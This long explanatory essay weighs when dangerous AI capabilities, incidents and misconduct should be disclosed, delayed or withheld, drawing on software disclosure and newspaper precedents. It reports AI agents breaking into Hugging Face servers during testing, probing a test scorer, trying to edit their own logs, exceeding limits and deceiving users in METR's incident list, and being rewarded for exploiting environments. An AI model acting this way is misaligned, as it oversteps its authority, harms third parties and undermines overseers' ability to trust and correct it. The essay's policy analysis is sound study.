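# When discoveries of dangerous AI capabilities or incidents should be withheld or delayed

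## What can be withheld, from whom, and for how long

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models usually learn about the dangers of those models before anyone else does, because they test the models before release, keep logs of what they did, and see failures that outsiders don't. Government institutes, independent testing groups and journalists sometimes learn of these dangers early too. All of them have to decide whether to tell others, whom to tell, and when. Telling people may let them protect themselves and may expose a careless company, but it may also help someone cause the harm. Researchers call this last risk an information hazard, which means a risk of harm from spreading true information.

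Most of the AI cases are recent, so the record of other fields that have faced this problem for longer matters here. Newspaper editors have had to decide whether to print state secrets, security researchers whether to publish flaws in software that millions of people still run, and biologists whether to publish work that might make a virus more dangerous.

### Three kinds of discovery

A dangerous capability is an AI model's ability to help cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or assisting weapons work. Developers mostly find these capabilities through testing, which can happen before anyone has been harmed. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was a substantial advance in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic withheld details of more than 99% of the flaws the model had found because they were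 still unfixed.

The line between ordinary and dangerous abilities is unclear. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. Vague definitions could lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, and others to hold back reports that might not be legally protected.

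An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside the limits set for it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count events that could have caused harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that public databases have recorded more than 9,000 harmful incidents since 2016. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that databases at the time did not track near misses, so a near miss inside a laboratory is about the easiest incident to withhold. An incident may also have a victim with a special claim to know about it. For example, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that during an internal test in July 2026, its models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

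Some events fit neither description well. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The company treated this as misalignment, meaning behaviour its makers did not intend, and so as closer to a research finding than a security incident. The label mattered because a European code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, and the wiki episode did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI then published its own rules for such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

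The remaining kind of discovery is misconduct. Managers may have ignored a test result, misled a regulator or broken the company's own safety rules, and an employee who knows about it may want to expose it. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority, an outside body or the public. Companies sometimes dispute the label and call the person a disgruntled employee instead, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. These cases differ from the others because the person who wants to speak has no authority to do so, and the disclosure would often embarrass the people who have that authority.

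### The fact and the detail

A company can disclose that a finding exists while withholding the operational details that someone would need to repeat or exploit it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has done this since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the product, the vendor or project responsible for it, and the date a 90-day deadline expires. It gives no technical information until then (Willis, 2025).

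Anthropic reveals even less at the start. Each entry in its public ledger of software flaws begins with a hash, a string of characters computed from the text of the finding. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the text, but once the text is public anyone can check that the two match. Anthropic adds a severity rating after it has told the software's maintainers, then adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the waiting period ends. The ledger held 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so outsiders can verify the content of a finding more reliably than its date.

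Revealing only that a model has a new capability can still do harm, because a rival or a hostile government learns that the capability is possible and perhaps worth funding. Willis could reasonably argue that software flaws are different, since hardly anyone is alarmed to hear that they exist. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay by METR, grants that secrecy about a model's existence or abilities does provide some security. METR is an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests models or reviews a company's safety claims. But its essay also gives an example in which knowing about the capability is most of the defence. People can distrust photorealistic pictures if they know that image generators can produce them of anything, but otherwise whoever has the model can fool them.

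Disclosures can also vary in detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a scale for information about a company's safeguards, which runs from a list of safety mechanisms, to figures on how well the filters work, to the filters' exact thresholds and internal weights. Each step up helps evaluators look for weaknesses and would help attackers in much the same way. But a company that announces only that its model was reviewed offers very limited accountability, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

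### Who hears

Victims need to know what has happened to them and how to limit the damage. Those who can fix the problem, often software maintainers, need the operational details quickly. Rival developers can check whether their own models do the same thing. Regulators can order changes or alert other agencies, and outside evaluators can test whether the company's account is true. Members of the public can change their habits, their votes or the products they buy, and they don't need the operational details for most of these decisions.

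Tiered disclosure means giving these audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Under an earlier, fuller scheme from Kolt and colleagues, only governments would learn how a developer trains its models. Governments, independent experts and rival developers that contribute reports of their own would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and reports of incidents and near misses. The general public would receive none of this information. Under the approach in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), the public would receive high-level summaries, while evaluators and regulators would receive confidential reports.

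Legal duties to report often extend only to the authorities. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public, according to *Whose Risks Count?*. "Disclosed" therefore doesn't always mean made public. Anthropic's ledger listed 5,087 "disclosed" flaws in early November 2026, meaning only that the company had told the maintainers. The ledger listed fixes for 629 of them.

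Withheld findings can also be shared with more people later. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, at first kept their findings inside the programme. Anthropic later allowed them to share more widely, which was consistent with what financial regulators had privately urged, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

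### Delay or silence

A delay ends on a set date or when an event occurs that outsiders can recognise. In software security, the established practice is coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix a problem learn of it first and the public learns of it after a fix or a fixed deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. The company's reason is rediscovery, when a second party independently finds what the first has kept secret. As models improve, a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

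OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines" for flaws it finds in other people's software, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). It usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it, for instance when attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer does nothing. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is vaguer. If a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, that developer will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so would help safety. The quoted passage gives no deadline.

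None of this proves bad faith. But an outsider can't tell an open-ended delay from a decision never to disclose, and can't say when a disclosure is late. A stated deadline lets anyone check. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, for example, lists a flaw that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Companies do miss such deadlines, but having a deadline makes the lapse visible. In November 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had not yet published some serious flaws that were past its own 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days.

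### One flaw, many dates

An invented case shows how the choices combine. A developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a serious flaw in a free software library that opens compressed files. Browsers, phones and hospital systems all rely on the library. An attacker could take over someone's machine by sending them a specially made file. One of the developer's security researchers confirms the flaw on Tuesday 12 January 2027. The developer follows Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and adds an early public alert of the kind Google uses.

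| Audience | What the developer tells them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the library | Everything, with a working demonstration and a suggested repair | 12 January |
| The public | The library has a flaw; the deadline is 11 February | 19 January |
| Regulators | An unreleased model found a serious flaw by itself; the test results | 20 January |
| An outside evaluator | The full logs of the test, in confidence | 20 January |
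| Rival developers | What sort of task the model managed and how to test for it, with nothing about the library | 25 January |
| The public | A repair is ready and everyone should install it | 2 February |
| The public | Full technical details | 4 March |
| Any victims | Attackers have used the flaw against them; how to shut the attackers out | The day the developer finds out |

Users have 30 days, from 2 February to 4 March, to install the repair before attackers can read how the flaw works. If the maintainers did not answer by 27 January, the developer would turn to an outside coordinator. If attackers were already using the flaw, the 30-day deadline would shrink to seven days.

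The repair on 2 February in the table fixes the flaw, so the reason to keep that flaw secret soon ends. But the model can still find other flaws, and no maintainer can repair that ability, so a delay in announcing it has no obvious end date. The 2024 proposal for an early-warning system would give defenders "maximal time to respond" before the public hears of a capability, but that standard is hard to turn into a date.

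If the model uses the flaw to enter another firm's server, the capability becomes an incident. The developer should tell that firm the same day and give it the logs it needs, though publishing those logs would be foolish. The discovery is instead about conduct if, for example, a director orders staff to tell the maintainers nothing until after a product launch on 1 March, and an engineer has the email. The engineer could reveal the order without describing the flaw, although a journalist might well ask for technical proof that the flaw was real.

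### The comparison with newspapers

Editors have made decisions like these for decades. A held story is a report that a news organisation could have published but delayed or dropped, often because officials said it would endanger lives or an operation. The editor weighs possible harm against the public's ability to hold powerful people to account. Much of the evidence about harm comes from people with an interest in silence, and the editor often can't check it. An editor can also publish the main fact without the details, or wait a day. Many of these secrets came out later, so outsiders could judge the decisions with hindsight, but it is too early to do that for most of the AI cases.

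The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper usually reports on others, while an AI company usually decides what to disclose about itself. An editor who holds a story gives up a scoop, but a company that withholds a finding may avoid bad publicity, lawsuits and the loss of commercial secrets, all of which Kolt and colleagues list among developers' reasons to keep quiet. The company's executives may both want secrecy and decide whether to keep it, whereas in a newsroom the official asks for secrecy and the editor decides. Competition is also a weaker check, because a rival newspaper can find its own source for a story, but the logs of an internal test may be stored only on one company's computers.

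In one respect, AI companies have a stronger case for delay than newspapers do. A developer can use the time to repair its model or warn the maintainers of vulnerable software, whereas an editor can mostly only wait for someone else to act. The comparison with newspapers mostly holds when an employee takes evidence of misconduct to a reporter, because the newspaper is then reporting on someone else.

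### Three views

Advocates of prompt publication want the facts out as soon as they are established, with few exceptions. Judging by the title of ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the company's chief executive took roughly this line after the break-in. Those who favour withholding think some findings should stay secret for as long as they remain dangerous, even indefinitely. A third group accepts delay under conditions fixed in advance, above all a deadline and a limited audience that can use the time. METR leans this way. It thinks responsible disclosure need not mean announcing a capability at once, but that developers should publish their policies for disclosing dangerous ones.

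Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for withholding is stronger if officials and companies who warn of harm are usually right, and weaker if their warnings often protect the people who issue them. How soon others will rediscover the secret matters as much, because withholding something a rival will uncover within weeks adds little safety and leaves defenders ignorant in the meantime. People also disagree about how far to trust whoever holds the secret: whether AI companies disclose promptly on their own, whether outsiders can inspect what they keep back, and whether employees can safely speak up when the company won't.

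## The case for prompt publication

Few defenders of prompt publication want everything published immediately. They argue that whoever wants to withhold information should have to justify it, and that somebody else should judge the justification. Lawyers and editors developed this argument for newspapers and governments long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Publicity as a check on power

The law professor Vincent Blasi gave the argument its usual name in *The Checking Value in First Amendment Theory* (1977). Blasi argued that free speech and a free press are valuable partly because they check the abuse of official power. As Hammack (2009) summarises it in *Vincent Blasi*, the press informs the electorate about the government, and the public then judges what the government did and reacts. Officials who expect this have a reason to behave better even before any reporter investigates.

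Blasi wrote about public officials. The public can't vote out an AI company's chief executive, so others, such as courts, legislatures or customers, have to respond instead. After the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and wrote that the American people "deserve to know the details", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. These officials couldn't have asked about the incident without knowing it had happened. The mechanism therefore seems to apply to companies too, although it is too early to say whether the inquiries will change how OpenAI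 behaves.

The American government must meet a heavy burden of proof to have a court stop a publication in advance. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But this rule only limits the power to silence others. It doesn't require anyone to publish, so newspapers may withhold stories and companies their logs. People who want AI companies to publish can borrow the principle that the burden of proof falls on those who want secrecy, but they would need a new law to enforce it.

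### How two editors decided

In June 2006 the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times revealed that the Bush administration was secretly monitoring international bank transactions. Officials had asked both papers to hold the story. The rival editors, Bill Keller in New York and Dean Baquet in Los Angeles, answered their critics together in *When do we publish a secret?* (Los Angeles Times, 2006).

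In the procedure they described, reporters first check the story with sources who have different points of view. The responsible officials then get a chance to comment. If they say that publication would endanger national security, the newspaper holds the story and listens, often off the record so that the officials can speak freely. The editors then weigh the public's interest against the danger and decide for themselves. They admitted they had "no magic formula" for this, but insisted that the decision "is not one we can surrender to the government".

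Officials know more than editors about the danger, but the editors' best evidence against leaving the decision to them was the behaviour of the Treasury Secretary, John Snow, who said he was scandalised by the 2006 banking story. In September 2003 Snow had taken reporters on a six-day tour to show off his department's efforts to track terrorist money. His team discussed many sensitive details, hoping to see them in print. This doesn't prove that the details in the 2006 story were harmless, because Snow's team had chosen what to reveal on the tour, but it suggests that officials sometimes decide what should be secret according to what suits them.

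Editors have an interest too, since they want scoops, and Keller and Baquet conceded that their reporters work without security clearances. The case for letting editors decide is that officials have better information but a worse incentive, and editors can learn some of that information by hearing the officials out.

Keller and Baquet did not publish everything, either. The New York Times had held articles that might have jeopardised efforts to protect nuclear material. The Los Angeles Times withheld information about American espionage in Afghanistan, which its reporters had found on computer drives bought in a bazaar. In other cases editors published the story but cut what the two men called "gratuitous detail". The Washington Post, for instance, reported that the CIA ran secret prisons abroad but agreed not to name the countries. Keller and Baquet defended a presumption in favour of publishing,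 which the title of a Washington Post opinion article from the same month, *When in Doubt, Publish* (2006), summarises fairly.

### The demand for records of what agents did

In AI, the most common argument for publication is that it lets outsiders learn from incidents. Three days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the break-in, Helen Toner, a former member of its board, said it should share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking, or whether the agents working under it had drifted away from its goals (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face*). The answer would help anyone who runs agents in teams decide which agent to watch.

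In an interview on 2 August 2026 (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for the law to require disclosure of cyberattacks by AI agents, "for everyone to learn from it and be able to understand them". He asked in particular for agent traces, which record what the engineers asked an agent to do and each step it then took. He argued that the traces would let outsiders tell whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake.

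Delangue seems to want a duty to disclose without much other new regulation. *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (Bolt, 2026) reports that by September he was saying existing cyber laws were probably sufficient to govern AI. He also has a stake in the matter, since his company was the victim and earns its money from openly shared models, and he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power as well as the traces.

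The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* compares his proposal to data breach notification laws. Those laws generally require a company to disclose that a leak of personal data happened, whose data it exposed and what those people can do about it. They don't require the company to publish a full record of the intrusion, which he also wants, so the comparison supports only part of his proposal.

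### METR's 44 cases

In July 2026, METR, the outside evaluator, asked companies to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on and how the agent's reasoning changed, then look for the cause, for example by checking whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*.

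METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25, the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone, and in five it did things that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The number is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. METR picked 18 of the cases as the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports a developer publishes about a model's abilities and tests) and three from one OpenAI blog post. Google and Meta also took part in the assessment for which METR compiled the list, but none of the cases came from their public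 documents.

Anthropic's incident count is seven times OpenAI's because Anthropic wrote more down where METR could find it, so the difference doesn't show that its agents behave seven times worse. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. For advocates of publication, the main problem is that outsiders can count only the incidents companies choose to disclose, which makes the company that discloses the most look worst.

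A legal duty to publish would remove that penalty for honesty, because every company would have to report. But it might also discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities or incidents, since they would have to publish whatever they found. METR acknowledged this risk in 2025, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. A duty to publish therefore probably needs to include a duty to monitor.

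### How much detail the argument needs

Voters and lawmakers can judge policies using the basic facts of an incident. During Delangue's interview, the presenter, Margaret Brennan, described a policy that lets the US government spend 30 days reviewing a model before its release. The break-in happened during testing, and one of the models involved had never been released, so a review before release would have come too late. Congress is also considering a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. To vote sensibly on it, members need to know how often agents escape, how much damage they do and how long companies take to notice, but not which commands the agents typed.

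Judging a company's conduct doesn't take much technical detail either. OpenAI disclosed in its report on the break-in that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that staff who received an alert on 27 June decided not to stop the evaluation. Those facts bear directly on whether the company was careful, and they would not help an attacker.

Engineers who want to prevent a repeat need much more detail than public reports usually give. These reports tend to leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that reporting processes built on such public data are not enough to understand these incidents. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument. The agents had already worked out how to get the answers to a test, and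 most of those that attacked were looking for information about the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had got the answers, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Outsiders at first believed that the agents had attacked to steal the answers, and a rival developer who trusted that account might have locked up its answer keys and thought the problem solved.

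But outsiders could correct the mistake without OpenAI publishing the traces. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, studied the incident for six days with access to information OpenAI had not made public, then published a 91-page report. So to learn from an incident, some competent outsiders need to see the details, and everyone needs to be able to read their conclusions. There is still a case for letting more people look, because the three relied on AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to get through thousands of pages of transcripts. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

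Delay can also make people suspect that a company is withholding information because it is embarrassing rather than dangerous, since outsiders can't tell which is true. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July that the company was still investigating, they had no way to know whether he was being careful or stalling. To its credit, OpenAI later published findings that embarrassed it, including that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. But Platformer points out that nobody had required OpenAI to publish so much, and another company might not have.

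Announcing an incident prevents a company from concealing it completely, but the company can still choose which details to disclose. Publishing everything would settle whether the withheld details are dangerous, but it would also release any that are. A safer remedy is for an independent reviewer to read the withheld details and say publicly whether the danger is real.

### What nobody can take back

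The most serious objection to prompt publication is that it cannot be undone, whereas a delayed story can still be published later. If the harm is uncertain, waiting therefore looks safer. According to PBS NewsHour's *New York Times Draws Criticism Over Intelligence Stories*, President George W. Bush said in 2006 that publishing the banking story did "great harm" to the country. If he was right, no correction could have repaired that harm.

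The objection is at least as strong for agent traces, because a complete record of a successful break-in is partly a set of instructions. Releasing OpenAI's traces would also probably expose how its systems behave with their safeguards loosened, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI over AI*. Anyone could copy the files and keep them until cheaper models were good enough to use them.

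Defenders of publication can reply that withholding information also has permanent effects. People lose weeks in which they could have protected themselves, and a legislature may vote before it learns what happened. Evidence can also disappear. The agents in the Hugging Face incident repeatedly tried to edit the logs of their own actions. They mostly failed, but later agents may succeed more often.

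Waiting is also useful only if the person who waits will learn something and then act on it. An editor who holds a story for a day to hear from officials learns something, as does a company still finding out what its agents did. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and it suggests narrower early ones that would give the public the basic facts sooner. A company with no questions left to answer learns nothing by waiting, and it could easily never publish, since it may prefer that the facts never come out.

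The objection applies much more strongly to operational detail than to the fact that something happened. A company can publish the fact now and add detail later, when it knows what is safe, but not in the reverse order. Keller and Baquet's papers did roughly this with the banking story. They covered the programme's reach and the questions about its legal basis and oversight, but did not dwell on how it worked.

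Publishing the harmless part of the news first is impossible when the fact itself is the dangerous part, as it can be with a new capability. The fact that a break-in or misconduct occurred is seldom dangerous. Hackers learned very little from the news that agents had broken into Hugging Face, while other developers learned that they should check their own test environments. The case for prompt publication is therefore much stronger for incidents and misconduct than for new capabilities.

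## The case for withholding

The best examples in favour of withholding are findings that are dangerous to know about even in outline. People who favour withholding can accept that openness usually does good. It is easy to show that some true information does more harm than good once it spreads, but much harder to show that the people who hold such information can recognise the danger and that they withhold it only for that reason.

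### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed about thirty ways true information can cause harm. Three of them matter most for AI findings.

A data hazard is a risk from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. For an AI model, the equivalent might be the exact wording that gets past its safeguards, or working code for an attack. Few people want to publish this kind of detail, and even Keller and Baquet cut it.

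An idea hazard is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that people could already have known. Someone who wants to do harm must search through many possible methods for a good one, so a hint about where to look saves them work. Bostrom points out that if officials talk constantly about defending against viruses, they suggest that viruses make better weapons than explosives do. Or suppose an AI developer publishes test results for its filters against twenty kinds of dangerous request, and the filters stop nearly all requests of nineteen kinds but only half of the twentieth. An attacker then knows which kind to try first, even though the developer hasn't revealed how to get past the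 filters.

"This was already public" is therefore a weaker defence of publication than it sounds. But visible censorship also attracts attention. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, the book became a bestseller.

News that a capability is possible helps imitators because it makes success seem more likely. Suppose a firm could spend $10 million trying to build a capability worth $30 million to it. If it puts its chance of success at one in five, its expected return is $6 million, so it doesn't try. Then a rival announces that its own model has the capability. The firm now puts its chance at three in five and expects $18 million, so it goes ahead, even though it has learned nothing about the rival's method. A hostile government or a criminal gang could reason the same way. Anthropic's announcement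 of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, warned defenders but may also have encouraged such imitators.

But the effect depends on how surprising the news is. If the firm had already put its chance at one in two, it would have expected $15 million and started work without any announcement. In a field where most developers expect their rivals' abilities to improve every few months, many announcements probably change few decisions.

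### One optimist is enough

So far the argument has assumed that only one party knows the secret. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences or build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

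Nobody in the story is selfish or reckless. Each scientist honestly estimates whether publication would do good, but their estimates vary. Because any one of them can publish, whether publication happens depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The winner is the person who valued the item most and so may well have paid too much, as Stuart Armstrong explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016).

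The arithmetic is short. Suppose that release would in fact do harm, and that each holder has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. Each then keeps quiet with probability 1 − p. If there are n holders who judge independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that somebody releases the information is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten holders each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With two holders it is 19%, and with twenty it is 88%. To bring the risk for a group of ten down to 10%, each member would have to err only about 1% of the time.

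These figures are correct only if the holders make their mistakes independently, which colleagues often don't. If all ten rely on the same flawed risk assessment, they will tend to be wrong together, and the true figure will be between 10% and 65%. The formula also applies only when release would be harmful. When release would do good, having many holders helps, because one or two overcautious holders can't stop it.

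Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from the late 1970s, when four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They argued that nuclear secrecy let a small elite decide policy, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. The same problem arises when two newspapers have the same story, because either can publish it alone. Officials who wanted to stop the 2006 banking story therefore had to persuade both Keller and Baquet.

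How far the curse applies to AI depends on how many people can disclose a finding. A company's executives may be the only people authorized to publish the logs of an internal test, but hundreds of employees may be able to leak them. If several companies reach the same capability at about the same time, any of them can announce it.

The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one holder of a finding can suppress it. Suppose that publication would do good, that ten reviewers must all approve it, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. There is then a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues' examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution that the others support. In AI companies that require several people to approve a paper, the curse may well produce too much secrecy. The essay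 *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish, and that "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo.

### Acting as if others had a vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. One is for the people who hold the dangerous information to share their data and reasoning until they agree. But people often still disagree when they have all the facts, and telling the other holders may itself spread the information.

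Holders who can't talk to each other can discount their own estimates of the benefit of publishing, much as a careful bidder offers less than they think an item is worth. A scientist who is inclined to publish would take into account that, if the decision comes down to them, everyone else who knows about the discovery has probably judged it too dangerous to publish. In one version of the paper's model, where a holder's estimate is typically off by about one unit, a lone holder should publish if they estimate the benefit to be above zero. One of two holders should publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 units, and one of four only if it exceeds 1. These thresholds assume that the holders know how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be, and that everyone follows the same rule. According to the paper, the method may typically be infeasible for real people.

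Holders can instead keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might vote, or follow an existing law or custom. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the following February could agree on safety guidelines. A holder who can't arrange a vote can imagine how one would go and act on the likely result.

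Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is the awkward case. Most of the people with clearance to read them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have done better if everyone had followed their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, goes a bit further by treating this as an admission that the historical record counts against the principle.

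One answer is that people may remember those who acted alone and turned out to be right, and forget those who did damage. People in the past may also have deferred to authority so much that encouraging them to act alone did some good, but scientists today might be less deferential. And the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have backed Ellsberg.

The people who know an AI company's secrets mostly work for it, and many would lose money if bad news got out. A vote among them on whether to disclose a secret would therefore be biased in the same way as the company's own decision. A wider vote would be fairer, but outsiders can't vote on a secret without hearing it, so somebody independent would have to learn the secret and decide for them.

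### The reasons companies give

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. The company deserves credit for listing these reasons separately, because preventing misuse protects the public, while keeping training methods from competitors mainly protects Anthropic.

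The public and a company both have an interest in secrecy when the company is protecting the security of its own systems. If testers find a way round the safeguards of a model that millions of people use, publishing the method would help attackers and embarrass the developer. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the public has little reason to want it kept secret, although disclosure could still embarrass the developer. A company that still refuses to discuss the weakness needs some other justification.

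Fear of helping rivals is harder to classify. Bostrom distinguishes an enemy, who becomes more threatening by learning something, from a competitor, who may only take your customers. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because it could accelerate other developers. The redaction protects Anthropic's lead. It also protects the public if faster progress is dangerous or if Anthropic's rivals are less careful, though most companies probably think that of their rivals. Safety research can raise the same problem, since work on how a model reasons may also show how to make it more capable. Withholding such a result slows only competitors if the company still uses it to improve its own models, which *On closed-door AI safety research* points out can happen.

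Much safety information might give rivals no real advantage. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by scientists from companies, universities and governments, compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats that sharing much safety research would benefit everyone with little or no loss of competitive advantage, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

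It may be too hopeful to expect AI companies to share their safety methods. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the self-driving car industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge, and one called data "the new gold". An AI company that wants customers to see it as the only safe choice has a similar reason to keep its methods to itself, even if an accident at a rival would hurt the whole industry.

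Companies may also fear that others will punish them for candour. METR's list of incidents shows that the developer that discloses most can look worst. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, recalled resistance on several projects to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. A former policy researcher there said it was much harder to publish research that described a problem without a solution. But Leo Gao, who also worked at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on such risks, though colleagues might have felt more pressure than he did. A senior researcher at Anthropic said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it didn't publish everything. These are a handful of personal accounts, collected in an essay that describes parts of itself as speculative. The essay suggests that most unpublished safety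 work has a more ordinary explanation, such as a lack of time to write it up.

A company that withholds a discovery for fear of punishment is protecting itself, but punishing disclosure could also harm the public. If critics attack every company that reports a problem, companies may stop looking for problems. A company also has a decent argument for briefly holding back an early result that people are likely to misread, because a false alarm could make them ignore a real one later. Other motives are harder to defend. The essay suggests that a company might hide a promising but expensive safety technique so that nobody can ask why it isn't using it, though no company has given that as a reason.

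### Who judges the danger

Withholding works well only if the people judging the danger are competent and have no stake in the answer. Companies know the most about their own models, but they have an obvious stake. Bostrom warns that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders owe their power to access to secrets. Even sincere insiders will naturally see publication as dangerous. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would make a country stronger even in purely military terms.

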